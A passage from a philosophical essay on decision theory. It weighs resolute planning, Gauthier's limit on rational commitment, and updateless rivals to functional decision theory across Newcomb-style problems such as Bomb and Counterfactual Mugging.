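McClennen discusses the objection that resolute plans are not feasible because an agent always chooses as though starting afresh, so people can make resolutions but cannot carry them out. This is doubtful as a general claim about psychology, since people sometimes get up early because they decided to the night before. If the objection means only that a *rational* agent would abandon the plan, it assumes that carrying out the plan is irrational, which is the point at issue.

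### The Binding Principle

A defender of CDT or EDT might instead blame the agent's circumstances. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne take this approach to a case called Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. The first is half of the apple, the next is a quarter, and so on. He offers Eve every piece within two minutes. She values the whole apple at 1 and each piece in proportion to its size. If she takes infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from the Garden, and she values expulsion at −10.

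No single piece makes the difference between taking finitely many and taking infinitely many, so under standard decision theory Eve should accept each one. She ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself at the start, she would take, say, the first hundred pieces and stop. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that the ability to bind oneself is valuable, and that Eve's lack of it is no reason to reject the theory.

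The idea behind this defence, which Meacham calls the *Binding Principle*, is that counterintuitive results do not count against a theory if they arise only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Under this principle, CDT's result in Two Rooms would not count against it, because an agent who could bind herself to take the envelope would collect $40. The same would be true of EDT's result in OR Blackmail, and defenders of the two theories would not have to give up Causal/Evidential Dominance.

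Meacham rejects the principle because giving the agent the ability to bind herself adds options, which makes it a different problem. He compares relying on that ability with excusing CDT's wavering in Death in Damascus, the original two-city version of Death on Olympus, by saying that tossing a coin would help. The agent in that case has no coin that Death cannot predict. Likewise, the claim that Eve would be fine if she could bind herself is about a different situation from the one she is in.

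He accepts a weaker excuse: if *no* decision rule could avoid a bad result without binding, the result is not a fault in any particular rule. But some rules do avoid it. Meacham's example is *committal decision theory*, which tells agents to do what they would have bound themselves to do. Like updateless decision theory, it ranks whole plans by the agent's initial credences, P₀, and it also uses their initial utilities, u₀:

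CoEU(plan) = Σ P₀(w | plan) · u₀(w)

The sum runs over possible worlds w. A causal version replaces P₀(w | plan) with P₀(w | do(plan)). The agent then performs whatever act the best plan selects for their present situation. They need no willpower or earlier commitment to do so, so the rule assumes the bold version of the transfer claim.

By this argument, Two Rooms and OR Blackmail still count against CDT and EDT, but it does not establish that committal decision theory is correct. Meacham acknowledges that his rule also has odd results. It recommends that the alcoholic go to the bar, and its evidential version recommends one-boxing in Transparent Newcomb.

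### A dilemma about resoluteness

*Resolute* versions of CDT and EDT would avoid the bad cases without any new options. But *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* argues that critics of FDT cannot use this defence without giving up their main premise, Causal/Evidential Dominance. If it is rational to take the envelope because that was the best plan, it should be rational for the same reason to leave the $1,000 in Transparent Newcomb, which violates that principle.

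Whether a resolute agent one-boxes depends on when they made the plan. A resolute EDT agent will one-box if they planned before seeing the boxes, even if the prediction was made before they were born. A resolute CDT agent will one-box only if they planned before the prediction. Meacham makes the same point about binding, using a predictor who acts before the agent is born. Still, carrying out even one such plan violates the dominance principle if the boxes are transparent.

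A critic could avoid this dilemma by adopting *restricted resoluteness*, which means carrying out the best plan unless one is certain that a particular alternative would turn out better. This policy never violates Causal/Evidential Dominance. In Room 2, the agent does not know what either box contains, so she may keep to her plan and take the envelope. The recipient of the termite email does not know whether there are termites, so he may likewise refuse, as planned. In Transparent Newcomb, the agent knows what both options yield and takes both boxes.

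The restriction has a natural motivation, since a plan is most useful when the agent doesn't know how things will turn out. But the plan to one-box was made for an agent who sees the million, so seeing it isn't a surprise that could make the plan obsolete. The restriction also limits resoluteness where resoluteness would help most. An agent who follows the restriction gains $5 by choosing Room 2 over Room 1, and then dies in the desert because Omega foresees that they won't pay.

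A causal decision theorist might say that the envelope is different because people who take a box usually find it empty. That makes the envelope look better even at the last step, whereas paying at the cash machine looks worse by any measure. But a theorist who appeals to average winnings needs a reason why average winnings don't also support one-boxing in the original Newcomb problem, such as the reason Spencer and Wells offer.

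So a critic can consistently allow resoluteness in one case and refuse it in the other. But they cannot justify resoluteness only by saying that it leaves the agent better off, because that reason applies with more force to the hitchhiker. They have to treat dominance between certain outcomes as an independent limit on good plans. This position is reasonable for someone who already finds the principle compelling, but it will not persuade anyone who doubts it.

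### The earlier self and the later self

*A Trilemma* describes the disagreement as one between two stages of the same person. Today you want to one-box tomorrow, because that will almost certainly make you a millionaire. Tomorrow you will say that the million is already there or already missing, so it would be foolish to leave the thousand. The author replies that you are the same person at both times, so you can decide which perspective to favour. Favouring the earlier one makes you better off in general, while little supports the later one except that following it feels rational.

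But many philosophers hold that whether an act is rational depends on how well it serves the preferences the agent has when they act. Thoma describes the worry about letting an earlier plan settle the matter as a worry about being moved by the "dead hand of the past". Thoma's own objection is that, in cases of temptation, the agent's preferences change. Once the viewer wants a second episode, her current preferences favour a strategy of watching two over one of resisting.

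Thoma's objection does not apply to Transparent Newcomb, where the agent wants more money throughout. The traveller's values also stay the same. In both cases only the agent's information changes, so the earlier self's plan serves aims that the later self still has.

But the change in information is also a reason to defer to the later self, and *A Trilemma* gives this too little attention. People usually defer to whoever knows more, and the person looking at the million knows everything they knew yesterday as well as what is in the box.

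Meacham considers a version of this worry when he asks why anyone should do what seems reasonable by their initial credences instead of their current ones. If "reasonable" means maximizing expected utility by current credences, he replies, the question assumes that committal decision theory is false. If it means following committal decision theory, the agent *is* doing what is reasonable now. He thinks we should judge a rule by its verdicts in particular cases. But Satan's Apple favours the earlier self, Bomb strongly favours the later one, and people disagree about the hitchhiker. Another option is to divide authority between the two selves, as Gauthier does. On his view, an agent should keep a commitment only if doing so leaves the agent no worse off than never having made it.

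### Good dispositions and irrational acts

William MacAskill accepts most of what defenders of FDT say about plans but denies that the same holds for acts. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he proposes evaluating acts, characters, rules and anything else by expected utility, so that the right option of each kind is the one with the highest expected utility. He calls this view *global CDT* when expected utility is calculated as in CDT. Global CDT can imply that the traveller should be someone who pays, and also that paying is the wrong act. MacAskill sees no contradiction, because the first verdict is about the traveller's character and the second is about an act, and a rational disposition can produce an irrational act.

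Kavka's comparison of intentions with beliefs strengthens this view. A billionaire could offer you a million dollars to believe that 2 + 2 = 5. The belief would be worth having but still false. Similarly, *A Trilemma* describes someone who can become a millionaire only by deciding that one-boxing is rational. MacAskill can agree that this belief would be profitable without agreeing that it is correct.

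A disadvantage of global CDT is that an agent who understands it may be unable to benefit from it. If the traveller uses the theory to decide what to do at the cash machine, they will not pay, and Omega will have foreseen that. To acquire the disposition to pay, they must stop using the theory to choose their acts. This is awkward but not incoherent, and MacAskill points out that utilitarianism can have the same feature, since some people would do less good if they became utilitarians.

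Global CDT also evaluates dispositions by their effects, so it does not favour one-boxing when the prediction came before the agent's birth. Schmied adds that people cannot form useful dispositions for situations they never anticipated. Once they are in one, an evaluation based on what they now know gives no weight to possibilities they have ruled out. MacAskill would probably see this as a strength.

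Schwarz suggests getting the benefits another way, by changing what agents want. Someone too proud to submit to a blackmailer will refuse to pay under CDT, and blackmailers will tend to leave such people alone. Likewise, an agent who cares about a twin's prison sentence as much as their own will stay silent when the police question them both. In the hitchhiker case, if repaying a rescuer is worth g to the traveller, paying yields $999,000 + g. The traveller pays whenever g is above $1,000, and Causal/Evidential Dominance requires this because paying is better by the traveller's own values.

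This works for ordinary social life, where people do have such motives, and it explains, without supporting FDT, why refusing blackmail can seem admirable. But Schwarz accepts that his agent would still two-box in both versions of Newcomb's problem, which he thinks hardly ever arise. Concern for others also gives no reason to drink the toxin, since drinking it benefits nobody. An agent whose values favored drinking it would have to value keeping to their own plans.

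### The "commitment theory" proposal

Schmied's July 2026 post on commitment theory relies on a motive of this kind. Schmied asks readers to make a "great commitment" to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have committed to doing. Someone who has made this commitment wishes at the cash machine that they could keep the $1,000, but pays out of loyalty to the past self who would have committed to paying while still in the desert. Schmied claims that commitment theory's practical recommendations match FDT's.

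The post calls the commitment tautologically good. It may be a tautology that a commitment worth making is worth making, but that doesn't show that people gain by adopting an open-ended promise whose contents nobody has worked out. Schmied leaves those contents to future research. One commenter asked whether they had just committed themselves to always demanding $9 in a game about dividing $10.

An agent who makes the commitment for CDT's reasons also does not fully match FDT. A commitment made today can influence later predictions, but CDT gives the agent no reason to apply it to earlier ones, whereas FDT recommends one-boxing even if the predictor acted a century ago. Schmied replies that nobody has been predicting humans accurately enough for this to matter. That is fair as practical advice, but the theories still disagree about the thought experiments.

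Schmied does not fully endorse the proposal, and says in a footnote that it ultimately fails because no one can avoid metaphysics. The summary of the post's series, *Decision theory and metaphysics*, also says that the full view makes no sense without metaphysical commitments. The post is meant to make the recommendations easier for sceptics to accept, and it does that quite well, because promising to take the bomb if it ever came to that is easier to understand than thinking one can still influence whether the bomb is there.

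The bearing of Schmied's proposal on dominance depends on whether the agent values loyalty to his past self. Schmied's agent in Bomb* says he would hate himself if he took the safe box. If he values loyalty enough to outweigh burning to death, then taking the bomb gives him the outcome he prefers and does not violate Causal/Evidential Dominance. If loyalty is not part of his utility, he knowingly takes the worse outcome, which Schmied concedes is irrational in decision theory's sense. In either case, someone could make the great commitment, pay Omega at the cash machine, and still believe Causal/Evidential Dominance.

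## Gauthier's limit on rational commitment

The transfer claim puts no limit on how bad a step in a good plan may be for the agent. It implies that the agent should take the bomb if that policy was best at the start. David Gauthier, a philosopher of the social contract, held a view close to this in the 1980s and withdrew part of it in 1994. On his later view, carrying out a commitment can still be rational when something else would certainly turn out better, but only if the agent ends up no worse off than if they had never made it. Gauthier therefore rejects Causal/Evidential Dominance, but his view still tells the agent to pay the $100 in Bomb.

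### Constrained maximization

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier argues that it is rational to keep fair agreements even when breaking them would be to one's advantage. MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, sets out the reasoning for a one-shot, two-person prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A *straightforward maximizer* always defects. A *constrained maximizer* cooperates with anyone they recognize as having the same disposition, and defects against everyone else. If people can usually tell whom they are dealing with, two constrained maximizers will cooperate and each get their second-best outcome, while straightforward maximizers get only their third-best. Gauthier concludes that constrained maximization is the better disposition to have, and that the cooperative acts it produces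 are therefore rational.

The claim about which disposition does better is open to doubt when more than two people are involved, because the answer can depend on who else is in the group. Sobel's *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization* describes a three-person dilemma with two constrained maximizers, Row and Column, and a straightforward maximizer, Level. If all three defect, Row and Column get 2 each. If Row and Column cooperate while Level defects, they get 3 each, so they have reason to cooperate even though Level benefits without contributing. Row could not gain by imitating Level. If Row defected too, Column would get only 1 by cooperating alone and so would defect, leaving Row with 2 instead of 3.

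A different objection led Gauthier to change his view. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit restates Your Fatal Threat, a case he first published in 1984. Two people share a desert island and can read each other's intentions. One keeps threatening to explode a bomb, hoping to enslave the other. The second person's only defence is to become a threat-ignorer, someone who never gives in to threats, and the second person acquires that disposition. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first person threatens to blow them both up unless the threat-ignorer hands over a coconut. If a good disposition makes the acts that follow from it rational, the threat-ignorer should keep the coconut and die.

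Gauthier accepted this conclusion in *Morals by Agreement*. He had also argued that a country that rationally threatens nuclear retaliation would be rational to retaliate if the threat failed. In both cases, as in Bomb, a policy that was a good bet beforehand requires an act that the agent knows will be disastrous.

### The 1994 conditions

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) replaces dispositions with courses of action and starts from a story adapted from Hume. A farmer's crops will ripen next week, and a neighbour's a week later. Both would gain by harvesting together. The neighbour will help first only if the farmer sincerely assures him that he will help in return, and the farmer is a poor liar. But the farmer is about to sell the farm and retire to Florida, so once his crops are in, returning the help would only leave him worse off. A farmer who always chooses whatever is best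 from then on can foresee this, so he cannot sincerely give the assurance and harvests alone.

Gauthier's solution uses *intentional compatibility*. An act is intentionally compatible with an agent's earlier acts if the agent could have performed each earlier act while intending to do the later one. Refusing to help is incompatible with the assurance, because nobody can sincerely promise help while intending to refuse it. But someone can buy a plane ticket while intending to stay at home, so staying at home is compatible with the purchase.

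Gauthier tries two simple rules before settling on a third. The first allows only acts that are compatible with everything the agent has done. This is too strict, because someone who foolishly promised to attend a trivial meeting "come what may" would have to miss the preparation for a vital interview. The second requires compatibility only with earlier acts that were rational. This is too lax, because a buyer who offered $100 for something whose owner would have accepted $50 could take the object, realize that the offer was needlessly generous and so irrational, and refuse to pay. Nobody who knew that the buyer reasoned like this would sell to them.

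The final version compares the commitment with no commitment at all:

1. If no earlier act restricts the present choice in this way, do whatever is best from now on.
2. If one does, estimate how well your life will go if you choose the best act compatible with it. Call this K, for keeping the commitment.
3. Estimate how well your life would have gone if you had made no such commitment. Call this N.
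4. If K is at least as great as N, keep the commitment. If K is less than N, do whatever is best from now on.

N is the *no-commitment baseline*. The buyer passes the test if the object is worth at least $100 to them, even though a lower offer would have been better, because N excludes every commitment of this kind, including better ones. N is used only for comparison, and the agent may have no remaining option worth that much. An agent who fails the test chooses from the options that remain, and might still keep the commitment if, for example, breaking it would ruin their reputation.

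The test also limits which commitments an agent can make. An agent who foresees that K will be less than N also foresees abandoning the commitment, and so cannot sincerely make it.

In the toxin puzzle, Gauthier recommends drinking because it leaves the agent $990,000 better off than never having formed the intention. He compares this with a case where the agent can convince the donor only by spending the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in their mouth and a timer set to release the toxin in the morning. That would be worth doing for a million dollars. Gauthier argues that deciding to drink must then be rational too, since it earns the same million without the unpleasant night.

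### Kept assurances and failed threats

A numerical example shows how assurances differ from threats. Suppose harvesting together is worth 7 to the farmer, harvesting alone 4, and taking the neighbour's help without returning it 10. Once the neighbour has helped, K is 7 and N is 4, so the farmer should return the help and forgo the extra 3.

Gauthier's example of a threat involves the same two farms. The farmer and the neighbour, who lives further along, share the upkeep of a lane. The neighbour plans to stop contributing, expecting the farmer to maintain the lane anyway. The farmer threatens to let it fall into ruin. Suppose the lane is worth 7 to the farmer if they share the upkeep, 4 if the farmer maintains it alone, and 0 if it is ruined. If the neighbour ignores the threat, K is 0. Without the threat, the farmer would have maintained the lane alone, so N is 4. The farmer should therefore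 abandon the threat, and a rational farmer who foresees this cannot sincerely make it.

The farmer has to honour the assurance only if it has worked, and by then it has already brought a benefit, whereas the farmer has to carry out the threat only if it has failed. Gauthier adds that an agent whose threat fails, unlike one whose assurance succeeds, learns that making it did not help, however reasonable it was. An agent who carried out the threat anyway would be ignoring this.

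Some assurances carry the same kind of risk as threats. In another of Gauthier's examples, mutual help has an 80% chance of being worth 8 to the agent and a 20% chance of being worth 0, while going without help is worth 5.

Assure and always return the help: 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4

Make no assurance: 5

The assurance is a good bet, but if the agent is unlucky, K is 0 and N is 5, so the agent would break the assurance. The agent can therefore promise to return the help only if things go well. The other person gets 10 if they help and the agent returns the help, 0 if they help and the agent doesn't, and 9 if they stay out. Helping in exchange for the conditional promise is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to them, so they stay out. Both people are worse off because the agent can't promise to return the help even if unlucky.

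Gauthier softens this result by letting agents adopt *policies*. A firm might adopt a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. Retaliating may lose money on one occasion, but the firm can compare its position with what it would have expected without the policy, counting both past and expected future benefits. If the policy is worth having overall, carrying out a failed threat can pass the test. The exception is what Gauthier calls an *apocalyptic* threat, where the agent would lose more if the threat failed than the whole policy could ever bring.

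### The test in four problems

One more problem separates Gauthier from FDT. In Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, Omega says that it has just tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks the agent for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, provided it predicted that the agent would hand over the $100 on tails. Omega is completely honest, and paying now has no further effects. Before the toss, the policies compare as follows:

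Pay on tails: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

Refuse on tails: $0

FDT recommends paying, while CDT and EDT recommend refusing because the agent already knows that the coin landed tails. Gauthier's agent also refuses, since keeping a commitment to pay would leave them $100 below the baseline.

The table assumes that the agent could have made the commitment before the prediction, and that without the commitment the predictor would have correctly foreseen that the agent would do whatever was best at the time. CDT and EDT agree in every row.

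| Situation | Outcome if the agent keeps the commitment | Outcome with no commitment | Gauthier | FDT | CDT and EDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit's Hitchhiker, at the cash machine | Alive, $1,000 poorer | Dead in the desert | Pay | Pay | Keep the money |
| Transparent Newcomb, million visible, full-box rule | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | One-box | One-box | Two-box |
| Transparent Newcomb, large box empty | $0 | $1,000 | Two-box | Two-box under the full-box rule, one-box under the either-way rule | Two-box |
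| Bomb, bomb visible | Burned to death | $100 poorer | Pay $100 | Take the bomb | Pay $100 |
| Counterfactual Mugging, after tails | $100 poorer | No change | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |

Gauthier's agent violates Causal/Evidential Dominance in the first two rows, where they keep a commitment while certain that breaking it would leave them $1,000 richer. But Gauthier's view limits how much they can sacrifice this way. If the best act now available is worth B, keeping the commitment gives up B − K. Since K is at least N, this is at most B − N, the amount by which the agent could now exceed the baseline. FDT has no comparable limit, as Bomb shows.

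The limit still allows some large sacrifices. In the sleeper case, the predictor wakes only those who will later cut off one of their own legs. An agent who resolved to do so before falling asleep should go through with it if life without the leg is better than never waking up. Gauthier's test excludes acts like taking the bomb, where the policy has brought the agent only harm.

*A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* states that Gauthier one-boxes in Transparent Newcomb but pays the $100 in Bomb. The claim about Bomb is correct, but the one about Transparent Newcomb is true only under the full-box rule, where the agent can commit to one-boxing on seeing the million and expects $990,010.

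*An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology* uses the either-way rule, under which the predictor fills the box only for people who would one-box whatever they saw. Gauthier's agent cannot qualify, because keeping a commitment to one-box on seeing an empty box would leave them with nothing instead of $1,000. They would abandon that commitment, and the predictor knows this. A commitment to one-box only on seeing the million would not lead the predictor to fill the box, and it would cost the agent $1,000 if the predictor filled it by mistake. The agent therefore makes no commitment, takes both boxes whatever they see, and expects $11,000, as a follower of CDT does.

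### When the prediction comes before the commitment

In all of Gauthier's examples, the agent commits first and someone else responds. The neighbour hears the assurance and then helps, and the donor detects the intention and then pays. In these cases it is clear what would have happened without the commitment. Newcomb's predictor, by contrast, may have filled the box before the agent had heard of the problem.

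Suppose the predictor filled the large box yesterday, and today, before looking, the agent resolves to take only that box. The box turns out to be full. If we take N to be what not making the resolution would have caused, the million would still have been there and the agent would have taken both boxes, so N is $1,001,000. K is only $1,000,000, so the resolution fails the test. Like a resolute follower of CDT, Gauthier's agent one-boxes only if the commitment came early enough to influence the prediction.

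We could instead say that if the agent were not going to make the resolution, the predictor would have foreseen this and left the box empty. N is then $1,000 and the agent one-boxes. But this makes an earlier prediction depend on a later decision that did not cause it, much as FDT does when it supposes that the agent's procedure returns something else. Someone who turned to Gauthier to avoid such suppositions would still have to accept them.

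The second reading also doesn't help an agent who has never made a resolution, because under the first step of the test such an agent should do what is best from now on. FDT requires no earlier resolution, so Gauthier's view is narrower in this respect whichever baseline we use.

The same question arises for the hitchhiker. If the traveller resolves to pay while Omega is watching, N is death, because Omega would not have rescued him without the resolution. If Omega decided last week after reading the traveller's file, then on the causal reading a resolution made in the desert did not cause the rescue, so Gauthier's agent keeps the money.

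### What the limit costs

The agent pays $100 in virtually every Bomb problem, while followers of FDT virtually never pay. In Counterfactual Mugging, the agent forgoes an expected $4,950. Under the either-way rule in Transparent Newcomb, the agent's result differs from FDT's by $979,000. A reliable blackmailer can collect $1 from the agent every time, because someone who had resolved to refuse but was threatened anyway would do better to give in.

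A policy can recover some of this if the situation recurs. According to LessWrong's entry on Counterfactual Mugging, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that most people would agree to pay if Omega regularly made such offers. Gauthier can agree. An agent who has won $10,000 once can lose a hundred tosses before falling back to the baseline, and even someone who loses the first toss can count the winnings they expect later. But this reasoning does not help an agent who will meet Omega only once.

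Repeating the problem has a less welcome effect in Bomb. Suppose an agent faces a Bomb problem every day and has a policy of taking Left, which saves $100 each day there is no bomb. If death is as bad as losing $10 million, then from the 100,000th problem onwards the policy will have been worth having even if the agent now burns to death. By Gauthier's test, the agent should then take Left despite the bomb. The limit rules out a fatal commitment only when the policy's total benefits are worth less than the agent's life.

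### Past benefits

Parfit had already raised this difficulty with a revised version of Your Fatal Threat. In this version, the threat-ignorer would have died long ago without the disposition, but keeping it now means death. A rescue party has just landed, so handing over the coconut would lead to freedom instead of slavery. Parfit was criticizing an intermediate version of Gauthier's view, on which it is rational to act on a disposition if acquiring it made one's life go better. But the 1994 test gives the same result for a person who *resolved* to ignore threats. K includes the extra years and N does not, so on this test the person should refuse and die.

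Gauthier has a partial reply, since he allows that an agent may reasonably change their mind when circumstances turn out significantly different from what they expected, and the rescue party may count as such a change. But we can suppose that the threat-ignorer expected to be rescued one day, and that a resolution with an exception for that day would not have worked. Parfit asks why a person should die to stay faithful to a disposition merely because it once saved them. Loyalty to a promise that has benefited us makes more sense to him, though he doesn't think this shows that keeping the promise is rational.

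One repair is to count only present benefits, so that acting on a disposition is rational if having it *now* is in the agent's interests. Parfit points out that this would destroy the argument for keeping agreements. Trustworthiness benefits the farmer while the neighbour is deciding whether to help. Once the crops are in, it benefits him only if he is negotiating some new agreement. Past benefits must therefore count if they are to justify returning the neighbour's help, but then they can also justify a pointless death.

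The 1994 version does avoid the objection raised by another of Parfit's examples, adapted from Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so the robber can see that threats are useless. While insane, the man burns his own manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. If acts are rational whenever they come from a useful disposition, burning the manuscripts is rational, which Parfit finds very hard to believe. But the man could have taken the drug while intending not to burn anything. Sparing the manuscripts is therefore compatible with what he did earlier, and burning them is irrational under the 1994 conditions.

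### Useful theories and true ones

Parfit objects more generally that Gauthier has shown at most that it would be useful to believe his theory. If a demon rewarded people for believing that rational acts require a pink bow tie, that belief would be useful but false. Gauthier agrees about the demon, but in 1994 he denies that his own argument has this form. Beliefs are supposed to be true, and their truth doesn't depend on how we reason, so a useful way of forming beliefs can still produce false ones. Gauthier sees no similar independent standard for individual acts. On his view, an act is rational if it comes from a rational way of deliberating, and a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes the agent's life go best, counting the opportunities it creates as well as the acts it selects.

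This position is coherent, but it will not persuade a critic such as MacAskill, who judges acts separately from dispositions. Gauthier argues that people who judge each act by its own expected results do worse, and MacAskill can agree without changing his judgment of the acts.

Parfit reports a related objection from Shelly Kagan, which takes the form of a dilemma. Gauthier at first used the standard theory of self-interest to argue for replacing it with his own. If the standard theory is true, Gauthier's incompatible theory is false, and if the standard theory is false, it doesn't matter what it recommends. Dean (1997), in *A Defence Of Constrained Maximization*, replies that the two theories need not conflict about the choice between them, because they disagree only about strategic choices, in which other people respond to what the agent is like. If choosing a policy is not itself strategic,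 the standard theory could be right about that choice and wrong about the choices that follow. Sobel questions whether this condition holds, since other people may adopt their own dispositions partly in response to the agent's, which would make the choice of a policy strategic.

### Dropping a commitment once it has worked

MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, argues that Gauthier's theories do not really recommend cooperation, because they face what the paper calls the *reversion problem*. If it is rational to have whatever disposition serves one best, then the farmer should be trustworthy only until the neighbour has helped. The farmer's most recent rational disposition would then be to refuse to help in return. The neighbour can foresee this and will not help. MacIntosh thinks the 1994 theory has the same defect, because once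 the crops are in, the farmer would be better off intending to refuse.

Dean thinks it perverse to say that a policy stops being the best one for a situation merely because the situation has arisen. This is a fair reply if nothing unexpected has happened. The 1994 conditions also block the change directly. Before the farmer can consider a new intention, the test restricts the options to acts compatible with the assurance, which excludes refusing.

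The remaining objection is about motivation. The farmer's desires have not changed, and they favour refusing. MacIntosh concludes that a rational agent must change those desires. Someone who needs to give an assurance should come to care more about keeping it than about saving themselves the effort of helping, and someone who needs to make a threat should come to want to carry it out. When they act, they then do what is best by their own values, so they do not violate Causal/Evidential Dominance. This extends Schwarz's suggestion about pride to every useful commitment, including apocalyptic threats.

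Sobel denies that the usefulness of having a desire can make the desire rational. On Sobel's view, a preference is rational if it would survive ideally thorough reflection on what it is a preference *for*, leaving aside the effects of having it. A person might know that only people who don't want wealth become wealthy, and still rationally want to be wealthy. If Sobel is right, MacIntosh's farmer has found a useful way of becoming someone else, but this gives the original farmer no reason to return the help.

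Michael Bratman, who disagreed with Gauthier about the toxin, later proposed a narrower condition for sticking to a plan against a present preference. Roughly, the agent should stick to the plan if they would be glad afterwards that they had and would regret giving up. This supports the viewer who stops after one episode. It doesn't support drinking the toxin, since someone who took the million and didn't drink would have nothing to regret. Nor does it support paying at the cash machine, if the traveller cares only about survival and money. Bratman's condition therefore agrees with Causal/Evidential Dominance when an agent's values stay the same and every payoff is certain.

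### Whether the baseline is arbitrary

Defenders of FDT make the opposite complaint, that Gauthier's view is too cautious, and his own argument about the couch supports them. Before the coin toss in Counterfactual Mugging, Gauthier's agent would pay almost $4,950 for a device that forced them to hand over the $100 on tails. In Bomb, they would pay almost $100 beforehand for a machine that pushed them into taking Left. If being strapped to a couch shows that it is rational simply to decide to drink the toxin, these devices seem to show that it is rational simply to decide to pay Omega or take Left. *An Opinionated Introduction* makes this argument about Counterfactual Mugging, asking why it should be irrational to do for free what followers of CDT and EDT would pay someone to make them do.

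MacIntosh also argues that Gauthier's position is incoherent. Suppose a sincere threat of retaliation would almost certainly prevent a nuclear attack, and a leader can come to intend retaliation only by being brainwashed. Refusing the brainwashing would leave the leader worse off, so Gauthier's standard for acts appears to require accepting it, but the resulting intention is irrational by his standard for intentions. This need not be a contradiction, because it can be rational, under a consistent theory, to make oneself irrational. But Gauthier criticized orthodox theories of rationality for this, saying that they leave agents having to outwit their own rationality. His own theory has the same problem with threats, though not with assurances.

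MacIntosh suggests two ways to understand the baseline. One is that a commitment must leave the agent with the consolation of still having done better than if they had never made it. The other is that Gauthier's agents choose commitments by avoiding the worst possible outcome instead of maximizing expected utility. The risky assurance fits the second description well, since the agent turns down a gamble with an average of 6.4 for a certain 5 to avoid the chance of getting 0. But Gauthier does not defend such caution as a general rule for gambling, and he calculates the value of the assurance in the ordinary way.

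A small change to Counterfactual Mugging shows how much can depend on the baseline. Suppose Omega gives $101 in advance to anyone it expects to pay on tails, and reduces the prize for heads to $9,798. Someone who would pay on tails ends up with $1 after tails and $9,899 after heads.

Expected gain: 0.5 × $1 + 0.5 × $9,899 = $4,950

The expected gain is the same as before, but Gauthier's agent can now keep the commitment, because even after tails they are $1 above the baseline. Moving only $101 from heads to tails raises the agent's expected gain from nothing to $4,950.

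Gauthier notices a related difficulty in a footnote. Suppose a commitment brings $1,000, honouring it costs $800, and making it had an unforeseen side effect that has already cost $300. Honouring the commitment would leave the agent $100 below the baseline, even though the bargain itself was worth making and the $300 is gone either way. He thinks policies could deal with such cases but does not work out how. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* also uses a baseline, which consists of the act CDT recommends and that act's expected utility. Its version of FDT treats this baseline as a default, not as a limit on the losses a commitment may impose once the agent knows how things turned out.

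Gauthier accepts that his limit has drawbacks, but argues that every alternative does too, because what looks best for a life as a whole changes as the agent learns more. An agent who always defers to the earlier judgement will sometimes knowingly choose disaster, and one who always defers to the later judgement cannot give a sincere assurance. The baseline lets an agent pay for benefits they have actually received, but not for benefits they would have received if a coin had landed differently. *An Opinionated Introduction* reports that students are often receptive to paying the hitchhiker's debt and begin to object at Counterfactual Mugging, which is roughly where the baseline draws the line. This is some evidence that the distinction matters to people. But Gauthier's reason for honouring commitments is that agents who can make them do better, and that reason does not support limiting them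 to benefits actually received.

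## What else functional decision theory needs

Gauthier rejects Causal/Evidential Dominance and still pays the $100 in Bomb, so rejecting the principle does not commit anyone to FDT. Rejecting it only removes an objection to FDT and to several rival theories. A defender of FDT has to explain why it is better than those rivals. They also have to show that it gives definite advice, since nobody has yet explained how to work out what would follow if a fixed function returned a different output. Finally, they need a positive argument for the theory, and the usual one is that people who follow FDT end up better off.

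### Updateless rivals

FDT differs from CDT in two ways. It is *updateless*, meaning that it ranks policies by the agent's prior probabilities, and it counts logical dependence as well as physical causation. These features need not go together. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) defines updateless versions of EDT and CDT, and a version of FDT that updates.

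They compare the six theories on Newcomb's problem, Transparent Newcomb, and a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of the agent. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

| | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb, million visible | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
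|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| FDT with updating | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

All three updateless theories leave the $1,000 in Transparent Newcomb and so violate Causal/Evidential Dominance. FDT with updating takes the money, as the principle requires, yet still cooperates with the twin. A good argument against the principle is therefore an argument for updatelessness. Such an argument does not show whether an agent should judge policies by evidence, by causation or by the output of a function.

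Updateless CDT one-boxes because the predictor reads the agent's policy, so the policy causes the prediction. It defects against the twin because the agent's policy does not cause the twin's. Anyone who thinks that twins should cooperate has a reason to reject updateless CDT. Updateless EDT is harder to dismiss because it agrees with FDT in all three cases. It uses the agent's prior to calculate the expected utility conditional on having each policy, then chooses the policy with the highest, much like the evidential version of Meacham's committal decision theory. It takes the bomb, and it refuses to pay the termite predictor because termites are equally likely under either policy. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT.

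### The gene and the lesion

FDT and updateless EDT disagree when a policy is evidence of something that does not depend on the agent's decision function. Suppose Newcomb's predictor only checks for a gene and leaves the large box empty for everyone who carries it. The gene is present in 99.9% of people with a two-boxing policy and 0.1% of people with a one-boxing policy. Updateless EDT then values the policies as follows:

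One-box: 0.999 × $1,000,000 = $999,000

Two-box: 0.001 × $1,001,000 + 0.999 × $1,000 = $2,000

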